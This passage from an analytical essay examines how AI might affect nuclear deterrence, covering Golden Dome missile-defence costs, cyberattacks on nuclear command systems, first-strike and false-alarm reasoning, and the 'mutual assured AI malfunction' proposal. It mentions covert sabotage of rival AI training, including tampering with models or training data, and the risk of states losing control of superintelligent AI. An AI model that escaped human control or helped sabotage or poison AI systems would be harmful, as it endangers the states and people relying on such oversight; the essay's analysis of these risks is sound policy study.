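Henry Obering (2026) disagrees, arguing in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* that better technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration proposed one. He is right that sensors, computers and rockets have improved a great deal since then, but decoys remain a problem.

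### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missiles and other aerial attacks from any adversary, including Russia and China. The first stage of the programme, now called Golden Dome, is more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon would link existing systems by 2028 to defend against rogue states and against a surprise strike on American leaders. By 2035 it would add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Twelve companies working on space-based interceptors have passed ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027.

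Golden Dome's funding is less certain. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the programme was using nearly $25 billion in November that Congress had already provided, but its 2027 budget remained unsettled. Senators on the appropriations committee objected to the Pentagon's reliance on one-off funding and asked for an independent cost estimate.

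Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Much of the gap may be because the two estimates cover different things. The Pentagon has kept its design secret and refused to brief the CBO, so the CBO priced a system that would do roughly what the president's order asked for. IPPNW's *Golden Dome or Golden Scam?* (2026), a report from campaign groups, gives a figure as high as $3.6 trillion.

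About 60% of the CBO's total is for interceptors in orbit. As The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains, the CBO assumed 7,800 of them, enough to engage ten missiles at once. Satellites in low orbit are always moving, so at any moment nearly all are out of reach of a given launch site. To have 20 in range, two for each of ten missiles, the United States would need to keep thousands in orbit. Each lasts about five years, so maintaining the constellation for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. The CBO adds that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they already have. The American Physical Society estimates that it would take about 40,000 interceptors to stop ten solid-fuel missiles, which burn out sooner and leave less time to intercept them.

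Using missile defence to protect American leaders from a surprise strike makes American retaliation more certain without threatening any other state's deterrent. But rivals have to plan for what the system could become, and no treaty has limited such defences since the United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The American Physical Society observes that a missile defence must be nearly perfect to protect decisively, but that it affects the arms race immediately.

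### Could AI make interceptors cheap enough?

Pimpale thinks a large AI lead would make a missile shield affordable, because cheaper interceptors could reverse the cost-exchange ratio. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender can counter each new missile for a tenth of its price. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, ready to stop missiles that survived a first strike.

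His figures are illustrative, but they assume a larger fall in cost than he forecasts. In his example, the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, but he expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold. At that rate an interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile.

The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough for each missile. If a missile carries one warhead and ten decoys that the defence can't tell apart from it, there are 11 targets, and firing once at each costs $1.1 million even at $100,000 per interceptor. The victim then regains the cost advantage, provided the decoys are cheap. An attacker relying on AI to cut costs therefore also needs it to tell warheads from decoys, or must hit missiles before they release either.

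Hitting them that early brings back the problem of satellites being in the wrong place. The CBO's design uses 7,800 interceptors against ten missiles, or 780 per missile. At an average of $22 million each, those 780 cost about $17 billion. A tenfold saving would still leave $1.7 billion per missile. A real intercontinental missile costs far more than $1 million, but far less than $1.7 billion. Cheaper rockets would barely help, since launch accounts for less than 5% of the CBO's total cost for the space interceptors.

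This comparison is a little unfair to Pimpale, because the CBO considered ten missiles launched together from one region. Forces that survived a first strike might fire at different times from different parts of the world. Their missiles would then pass under different parts of the constellation, so the same 7,800 interceptors could engage more than ten in all. Orbital interceptors look most plausible against scattered launches like these. However, a single surviving Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles from one location.

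### Stopping the order to fire

Nuclear command and control is a large target made of many separate parts. The American one has more than 150 systems, according to Lalwani, including satellites that detect the heat of a launch, ground radars, detectors for nuclear explosions, fixed and mobile command centres, and the communications links between them. States build in redundancy so that losing one part doesn't disable the rest. Separate networks use different frequencies and software, and some parts may not be digital.

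AI might help an attacker find mobile command posts or target satellites and airborne command planes. It offers little against the deepest bunkers, some of which lie about 700 metres underground. Even a rival that knows exactly where these are may be unable to destroy them with a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

Some states have also made arrangements to retaliate even if their leaders are killed. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may contain an order to fire. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which Winter-Levy describes as designed to trigger retaliation automatically if the national command had been destroyed. An attacker that disabled the national command in either country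 could therefore still face retaliation.

AI could make the most difference through cyberattack, which is also the hardest route to assess. An intruder might in principle blind warning systems or delay orders. Winter-Levy thinks these networks almost certainly have flaws, but they also have defences, and governments guard few networks more closely. Pimpale, who is generally more optimistic about what AI could do for an attacker, doubts that anyone could hack a warning system outright. He expects attackers to use flaws found by AI to cause confusion, delay or doubt.

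The effect of a delay depends on the weapon. Missiles in silos must launch before the attacking warheads land, so a ten-minute delay could mean losing all of them, whereas a submarine can wait for weeks. Winter-Levy suggests that a delay might give the attacker time to track submarines and truck-mounted missiles. This is plausible for the trucks, but a few hours would hardly matter for submarines, since even Stefanick's artificially easy hunt took months.

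The attacker also has no safe way to find out whether the cyberattack would work. Testing it on the real network could look like the start of a first strike, and a copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a network that its owner keeps secret. The attacker would probably need to gain access well in advance and keep it until the day of the attack. The longer an intruder stays, the greater the risk of discovery, and a government that finds a rival inside its nuclear command system may conclude that war is coming. The attacker can also lose access without warning when the owner replaces equipment or repairs a flaw for unrelated reasons.

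### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI became much better at finding software flaws in 2026. Pimpale cites Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as a demonstration. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from the technology site Clubic (2026), reported more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, about the same share as before, which implies that the number exploited also roughly doubled.

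Repairs have not kept up everywhere. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. But in Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the people who maintain the software, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Hurried repairs can do damage of their own. The US director of national intelligence blamed one for an outage at the National Security Agency in November, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*

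AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but that leaves open what the findings might mean for military networks, which rely on cryptography to show that a launch order is genuine.

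Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary software that anyone can buy or download and then search for flaws. The owner of a nuclear network has an advantage over attackers because it can use AI to search its own code and equipment, while a rival has to guess at both. The owner needs AI of similar quality to the rival's, but it may not have to wait long for it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) measured the lag between the leading models and those that anyone can download. A government could still be exposed if it used those months badly, or put off repairs for fear of breaking a system that must never fail. Governments may also be creating new weaknesses by increasingly integrating AI with nuclear command and control, a trend described in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

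### Using both together

An attacker would want to combine missile defence with attacks on command systems, so that its defences faced fewer missiles. If the 50 surviving warheads in the earlier example are now each on their own missile, and a cyberattack leaves each crew with a 50% chance of receiving the launch order, then 90% interception gives each warhead a 5% chance of arriving. An average of 2.5 warheads would get through instead of five, but the chance that none gets through would still be only about 8%.

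The same cyberattack is far more effective if all 50 warheads are on one submarine. Half the time the order never arrives and nothing is launched, so the attacker has about a 50% chance of escaping unharmed. A letter of instructions in the captain's safe removes most of that chance, because the crew can launch without the order.

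## Would a leader trust an AI-enabled first strike, and could fear of one cause war?

Even if AI gave a state a good chance of disarming its rival, a leader would still have to decide whether to attack. That decision depends on how far the leader trusts the estimated chance of success and how likely war already seems. The rival cannot be sure that its weapons would survive, and it might protect them in ways that make an accidental war more likely.

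### An attack that nobody can rehearse

Lalwani described a thought experiment to 80,000 Hours in which advisers tell the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. To act on this, the president would have to believe that the system had overcome every decoy and countermeasure, including any that China was saving for a war. He would also have to fire hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons in an attack that had never been tested. If the system had missed one submarine, the United States could lose dozens of cities.

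A leader told that a first strike would very likely succeed would also have to consider whether the AI system behind that estimate is reliable. Suppose the system reports a 99% chance of success. The president thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is sound and a 10% chance that misleading inputs have made its estimate wrong, in which case the attack has only a 50% chance of working. The overall risk of failure is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. Most of that risk comes from doubt about the system itself. If engineers raised the reported figure to 99.9%, the risk would fall only to 5.1%.

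An attacker could gather some evidence in peacetime by firing test missiles, or by sending a submarine to check whether a Russian one was where the software had estimated. The US Navy in effect rehearsed for years by trailing Soviet submarines. But these exercises test one part of the attack at a time, against a rival following its ordinary routine. They can't show whether hundreds of strikes would succeed within minutes of one another, or what the rival would do once it was on alert.

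Winter-Levy added that leaders may hold back even when they have the advantage. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. Its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate such an attack, and they did not want another war or the blame for starting one. The precedent is encouraging because they held back even though the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. But this also meant they did not have to fear a Soviet nuclear attack, and a leader who expected one might decide to strike first.

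### Two cities or twenty

American plans to destroy enemy weapons in a war, which strategists call damage limitation, do not depend on destroying them all. Supporters argue that losing two cities is far better than losing 20. Most academic specialists reply that even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would be devastating, so a strike that destroyed the other nine-tenths would achieve little. Winter-Levy thinks that how much damage is unacceptable is a political question rather than a technical one, and hard to answer in advance.

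The supporters' argument gets stronger as war seems more likely. Suppose a leader expects to lose 20 cities if the rival strikes first, and two if the leader does. If the leader counts only their own side's cities, attacking means losing fewer on average once the chance of a rival attack passes 2/20, or 10%. If the rival could still destroy ten cities after a first strike, that threshold would be 50%. AI that turned a poor first strike into a good but imperfect one could therefore change the decision in a severe crisis. In ordinary times, when the chance of attack is far below 1%, waiting is still much better.

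This arithmetic leaves out the millions who would die in the other country and the chance of settling the crisis by negotiation. Even so, it limits the argument about confidence. The impossibility of a full test is a strong reason not to strike first when no attack seems imminent, but a weaker one for a leader who believes that the missiles are coming anyway.

### Windows of advantage

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least sure that their conclusion would hold in what AI researchers call a fast takeoff, in which systems go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. This possibility looks less remote than it once did. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that leading technologists warned in July 2026 they could be close to automating AI research.

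Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage with how quickly the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster, the threatened state is temporarily vulnerable. How long it stays vulnerable also depends on when it finds out. Suppose an attacker needs 12 months to turn new tracking software into a usable plan of attack, and its rival needs nine months to put countermeasures in place. If the rival learns of the software at once, its countermeasures are ready before the attacker's plan is. If it learns ten months late, its countermeasures aren't ready until month 19, and the attacker has had seven months in which to strike.

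A rival could plausibly discover an advance late if it is in software, since outsiders might see no sign of it. But the attacker would also have to know that it still had the advantage. A rival that had quietly changed its patrol routes or built new decoys might already have removed it, and the Modern War Institute expects leads in this contest to be brief and hard to judge at the time. Armed forces are also slow to absorb new technology. They would have to test the system, rewrite their plans and prepare thousands of steps without alarming the rival into attacking first. Winter-Levy thinks these delays would outlast the technical ones. He also points out that leaders know what nuclear war looks like, whereas nobody knows how bad it would be to lose a race to AGI.

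These are good reasons to expect hesitation, but a government would hesitate less if it believed it was about to lose its chance to strike. It might then cut short the testing that would have revealed a flaw in its plan.

### Winning concessions without an attack

A state could benefit from being able to disarm a rival even if it never did so. RAND examined this possibility early, in three 2017 workshops on how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040. Reporting the results in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) argued that a state might give way in a crisis before anyone had made a threat, merely because it feared that its rival could disarm it. Accurate conventional weapons would be especially useful for this kind of pressure because threats to use them are far more believable than nuclear threats. Pimpale likewise expects a state with a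 large AI lead to gain enormous bargaining power without firing a nuclear weapon.

Coercion requires less certainty than attack. Suppose both governments think a disarming strike would have a 30% chance of success. The 70% chance of nuclear retaliation is reason enough for the stronger state not to attack, but the weaker state might still make large concessions to avoid a strike that has a 30% chance of destroying its entire deterrent.

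The stronger state would still have to make its threat believable, but the more it revealed about how it found its rival's weapons, the more easily the rival could hide them. Resolve also matters. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet have had little success in forcing it to give up things it cares about. But North Korea believes it can retaliate, so its defiance is weaker evidence of how a state that doubted its ability to retaliate would behave.

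### How fear alone can do harm

Participants in the RAND workshops disagreed about whether AI could expose a state's nuclear forces. In one session, a group of mostly nuclear-security experts concluded that it could. Another group, which included a specialist in machine-generated fakes, thought the defender could always fool the software. Geist and Lohn sorted the participants into three camps. "Complacents" thought the technical problems were too hard for AI to solve. "Alarmists" expected AI to make existing forces vulnerable and wanted it kept out of nuclear war altogether. "Subversionists" were more interested in how an enemy might hack or mislead the AI.

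Geist and Lohn concluded that whether a tracking system worked might matter less than what governments believed about it, since one that did not work could still destabilise relations if a rival thought it did. They suggested that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already worked, perhaps because the threatened state would still have time to act. They gave little attention to superintelligence because they thought it would either save or destroy humanity and so make nuclear strategy trivial. Their study therefore hardly covers the rapid progress in AI that Winter-Levy and Lalwani now treat as their largest uncertainty.

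A state that doubts its second strike has several ways to respond, and most of them carry dangers:

- **Enlarging the arsenal.** More weapons are harder to destroy, but they can look like preparation for a first strike. Geist and Lohn recall that the size of the American arsenal had this effect on Soviet leaders.
- **Launching on warning.** To save its missiles, the state fires as soon as its sensors report an attack, so a false alarm could start a war.
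- **Delegating authority.** If field commanders can launch on their own, killing the leadership does not prevent retaliation. It also means that more people could start a war by mistake.
- **Attacking satellites.** This would help launchers to hide, at the risk of looking like the start of a war.

Geist and Lohn write that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter but apparently rejected it in favour of one that passed authority to field commanders and kept a human in the decision. North Korea went further in a 2022 statement, quoted by the Modern War Institute, that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Less drastic precautions against a first strike also add risk. Winter-Levy mentions launchers that have to drive faster and crews who communicate less for fear of interception.

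### From a reported breakthrough to a false alarm

An imaginary state keeps most of its nuclear missiles on trucks and plans to retaliate only after an attack has landed. Its intelligence service reports that a rival's AI can now follow the trucks in real time. The report may be exaggerated, but officials can't disprove it, and they could lose their deterrent if they underestimate the danger. They decide the missiles must be ready to launch before incoming warheads arrive, so they mount warheads they used to keep in storage and adopt launch on warning.

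The leader now has to decide within minutes whether to launch. Suppose an alert takes four minutes to reach the command centre, and sending the order and launching the missiles takes another five. That leaves the leader 21 minutes to decide if the attacking missile has a flight time of 30 minutes, but only one minute if it comes from a submarine near the coast and arrives in ten.

With so little time, officials may stop waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm the first. Suppose the satellites produce one false alarm a year, and ground radar wrongly confirms one in every 1,000 of those. A state that waits for both will face a confirmed false alarm about once in 1,000 years, while a state that acts on the satellites alone will face a false alarm every year. Most will come on quiet days, when the leader has good reason to disbelieve them. The danger is greatest during a crisis, when the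 rival has moved its forces and officials already half expect an attack. The leader might then order a launch in response to a false alarm, and the rival would retaliate.

This sequence can happen even if the tracking system doesn't work. The state could have stopped it early by putting up netting, building decoys or relying more on submarines, all of which protect its weapons without shortening the time for a decision. Keeping warheads in storage would also have helped, because crews cannot fire a missile in response to a false alarm if its warhead is in a depot.

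### What the nuclear powers have done

The three largest nuclear powers are all modernising their forces. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates the number of warheads available for use, excluding retired ones awaiting dismantling. In the table, "deployed" means on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Deployed, January 2026 |
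|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| China | 600 | 620 | about 34 |

Most of Russia's apparent increase comes from a revised estimate of its shorter-range weapons. The figure of 34 for China is very uncertain, but China almost certainly stores most of its warheads separately from their launchers.

China has moved some way towards launch on warning. The Pentagon calls China's approach "early warning counterstrike" and reports that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars can then probably confirm the alert. China has also loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields, although there is no public evidence that they carry nuclear warheads. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and launching on warning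 would be consistent with that promise if the warning were correct.

There is little sign that AI caused any of this growth. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) links rising nuclear dangers to the breakdown of arms control and worsening relations between states. The institute expects American and Russian deployments to rise. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range forces, expired in February 2026, and some Americans want more deployed warheads in response to China's. The timing does not suggest that AI was the cause either, since the Pentagon found that China produced warheads more slowly in 2024 than in earlier years, while AI was improving quickly, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026).

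Fear of AI-assisted tracking appears in Chinese writing. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report that argued AI could upset the balance between major powers just by weakening the credibility of retaliation. The report said that American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased concern in both China and Russia, and it listed attacks on the enemy's sensors among the possible responses. This shows that Chinese specialists were worried, but not that their worry led the government to build more missiles.

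Around 2000, Russia planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn think that anxiety about American threats to the mobile missiles helped change that plan. Russia instead developed the Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile. Its silos would probably not survive an attack without active defences, which puts pressure on Russian leaders to launch early. AI was at most one part of the threat to the mobile missiles, along with better sensors and more accurate weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) gives other motives for Russia's modernisation, including parity with the United States, national prestige and the weakness of its conventional forces.

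### AI in early warning, and the promise of human control

So far, AI has most clearly affected the software around nuclear weapons. Saalman finds signs of AI in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms, and in many American systems that support nuclear forces. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Governments keep the details secret, but Kristensen and Korda write that analysts assume AI mainly does supporting work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and that it does not choose targets or advise leaders in a crisis.

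Faster processing could make a false alarm less likely to end in war. If software cut the time for an alert to reach the command centre from four minutes to two, the leader in the example above would have three minutes instead of one, and could wait for the radar. The gain disappears if the armed forces use the extra time to launch sooner, or if officials trust the software too readily. Kimball warns that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

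In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement grew out of talks on AI that the two governments held that May, so it is one of the few nuclear policy steps that AI plainly caused. It was a political declaration that did not define human control or provide a way to check compliance.

The status of the commitment to human control of nuclear weapons has since become less clear. Saalman notes that a Chinese white paper of November 2025 returned to older, vaguer wording, which says that "relevant weapons systems" must stay under human control. That wording can include nuclear weapons, so China has not withdrawn its commitment, but it passed up a chance to repeat it. The United States promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop", but the Trump administration published no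 review of its own in 2025. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the nuclear-armed states had still not held sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice.

Even if both governments keep to the statement, it does little to prevent a false alarm, because it covers the decision to fire but not the software used to warn leaders that an attack is under way. A president with one minute to judge an AI-filtered alert would still be in control in the sense the statement requires. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time. A government is unlikely to agree while it doubts that its weapons would survive the delay.

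## What does mutual assured AI malfunction propose?

A state that fears for its nuclear deterrent can protect its weapons or attack the AI project that threatens them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of such attacks as a source of stability. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which any state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. MAIM is part of a wider strategy that also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared in March 2025.

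### The argument

The case for MAIM runs as follows:

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten every other state's survival. If the rival lost control of it, the AI itself would be the danger. If the rival kept control, it could use the AI to dominate everyone else.
2. States can disable a project of this kind for far less than it costs to build.
3. They will therefore sabotage any project that looks like a bid for monopoly, rather than wait to see how it turns out.
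4. Since such a bid would fail, no state should attempt one.

The fear of domination rests on the prospect of "superweapons". In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the examples of missile defence and of tracking submarines and mobile launchers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) emphasises speed more than any single weapon. If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop and field new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure those rivals, because nobody could enforce them afterwards.

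The claim that sabotage is easy rests on AI projects being large and exposed. The leading ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks told Frazier that one unknown flaw in Slack, a workplace messaging program, would let China read almost everything the main American companies were doing. But spying on a project is easier than stopping it, and a state also has to consider how its victim would respond.

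Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) deters mainly by denial, because sabotage takes away what the rival hoped to gain, whereas mutual assured destruction deters by punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur does not need forces that can survive a first strike. Deterrence can work even if the victim does not know who attacked, since a state that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. Most of these attacks would be preventive rather than preemptive.

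Fear of domination and fear of losing control justify different attacks. A state worried about domination needs to stop only a rival that is pulling far ahead, but a state worried about loss of control has reason to stop anyone who builds superintelligence carelessly, including an ally or its own companies. Evidence that the leading countries are closely matched in AI therefore weakens only the argument based on domination.

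### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses from mild to severe.

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Steal details of the project and learn what to target |
| Covert sabotage | Use planted or blackmailed insiders to tamper with the model or its training data, or hack the training process so that it quietly produces a poor model |
| Overt cyberattack | Disable a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant |
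| Physical attack | Strike the data centres themselves |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack. Its model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Training a large model often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so its developers might mistake sabotage for a bug. According to the paper, physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

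However, an attack that looks like a bug gives no warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to show a rival that it is nearing a red line (a threshold that triggers a response if crossed), but the rival can only learn this if it realises it was attacked. A saboteur would have to choose between staying hidden and using the attack as a warning, or send the warning separately through diplomats.

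The proposal's clearest red line is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. Human researchers who use AI as an assistant would not cross it, but outsiders might not be able to tell the difference in time to act.

### Keeping the balance steady

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will threaten one another's AI projects whether or not anyone adopts its advice. It warns that without preparation each side would have to guess what the other would tolerate, and it recommends that governments explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance. A government that recognises a cyberattack as a limited response to its AI project is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war.

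Several of the proposed measures would keep a maiming attack from doing wider harm. States could improve their cyberweapons so that they would not need missiles. They could also build large data centres far from cities, as nuclear powers did with many of their missile silos. Hendrycks explained to Frazier that an attacker can stop a data centre by disabling the power plant that supplies it, but if the same plant supplies a city, the attack hurts civilians and makes retaliation more likely.

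States would also need to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. The authors hope the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to accept inspections, since a state that refused would risk an attack based on a rival's suspicions. They suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, because they could examine code on site and report only whether the project had broken the rules. A human inspector would learn secrets in the process. Export controls on chips and measures against smuggling would keep the hardware away from terrorists and reckless governments, whom threats might not deter.

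All this requires states to leave their projects at least partly exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them so heavily that a rival would think the state was preparing a bid for dominance. Few governments would easily accept that for an industry they regard as vital.

### Against a Manhattan Project

The authors also argued against a 2024 proposal for an American "Manhattan Project", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Under this plan, the United States would concentrate money and researchers in one government effort, reach superintelligence first and use it to secure a lasting monopoly on power.

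Hendrycks told Frazier that nobody could keep such a project secret. Satellites would detect a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. He said that Chinese citizens make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the main American companies, and that China could put pressure on their families. Dismissing them would slow the project badly, but keeping them would leave it open to spying. Hendrycks and colleagues also object that the plan relies on China and Russia doing nothing as the project advances, even though its success would leave them at America's mercy.

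This last objection is the most important, and it applies whether or not sabotage is easy. Even an attack with a modest chance of success could look worthwhile to a government that believed it was about to lose its independence. But the objection depends on that government believing that superintelligence is near and would be decisive.

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects both leaving AI developers alone, which would do nothing to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and relying on a voluntary moratorium, which a state could break in secret. Under MAIM, which would not ban AI in general, states could still compete in chips, robots, drones and ordinary uses of AI.

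The authors do not intend the standoff to be permanent. They hope that AI will make countries richer and that relations between the great powers will improve. States could then begin a slow intelligence recursion together, under international supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on sharing the benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence by sabotage to hold for some years, until better verification can replace it. The supervisors would need to be confident that nobody was running a faster recursion in secret, which would require much better inspection than the standoff does.

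### Yudkowsky's proposal of 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about superintelligence for more than 20 years, had already proposed using force against data centres. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Countries would shut down their large clusters of AI chips and track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. He later said this applied to nuclear-armed countries too, but he had not suggested using nuclear weapons.

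Under both Yudkowsky's proposal and MAIM, a sufficiently dangerous AI project can justify an attack on another country's territory. Yudkowsky wanted a coalition to enforce a ban that its members also obeyed, because he expected superintelligence to kill everyone, no matter who built it. Under MAIM, each state acts for itself, partly to preserve the balance of power, and may keep developing AI as long as it does not make a bid for dominance. This makes MAIM easier to start, because no state has to sign an agreement, but each government must judge for itself when a rival has gone too far.

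### Would a lead be decisive?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world. They argue that this depends on the size of its lead, and that China might never be far behind. They put the gap at about six months in 2025. China could probably also steal an American model, because a trained model is a set of files that somebody can copy. Nuclear powers could also protect their forces well enough to retaliate after a first strike. The physical limits on finding submarines and intercepting missiles support this last point.

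Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues against the idea of a single moment of victory in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects progress to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would have to make the products, so many advantages would take years to appear. Uneven progress would especially hinder a state planning a disarming strike, since a huge lead in software would not be enough if its lead in undersea drones were small.

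Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, takes a similar view in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which might not always be possible. Even a state that could defeat any rival might decide not to. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes being able to win from being able to win while suffering almost no harm. For example, the United States might be able to defeat China but still lose cities if a few Chinese nuclear weapons survived its attack.

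Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Hendrycks gave Frazier the example of a company with about 200 researchers. Once it has an AI that does world-class AI research, it can run 100,000 copies, each working day and night at 100 times human speed.

Overall progress would speed up by much less than you might expect from those numbers, because the copies would have to share chips and wait for experiments. But even a modest acceleration could matter. Suppose the leader starts a recursion while its rival is some months behind. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be, in months of progress at the old pace, when the rival reached the same starting point.

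| Lead at the start | If research runs twice as fast | If research runs ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 60 months |

If research speeds up tenfold, a six-month lead becomes a five-year lead. If the rival then starts its own recursion at the same speed, the gap stops growing but does not close. Theft would help the rival less than usual, since a model stolen three months earlier would already be 30 months out of date. Early theft would still be valuable, because it could let the rival start its recursion sooner.

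The table assumes that research stays fast and that each month of progress remains equally useful. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt both assumptions. Returns to research usually diminish, and Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware, electricity and industrial capacity to become the limit on progress. If progress levelled off after a year, the rival would reach the same plateau a few months after the leader. The leader would have only those few months to use its advantage, which is very little time to build satellites or interceptors but might be enough for a cyberattack.

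The size of the lead therefore depends on how much research speeds up, how long the acceleration lasts and how quickly the leader can turn the research into weapons. Nobody has measured these for a full recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. Their argument gives states a good reason to prepare, but a weaker reason to attack a nuclear power.

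In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM agreed that states would have less reason for sabotage if the gap between them were reliably small. The defender also suggested that stealing a model might count as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap. This stretches the term, since theft leaves the leader's project running. Theft could still be a milder remedy than sabotage for a state that fears domination by a rival, but not for one that fears losing control of AI.

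### The gap in late 2026

Publicly available models are close in capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are free to download, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, and that gap matters more for sabotage.

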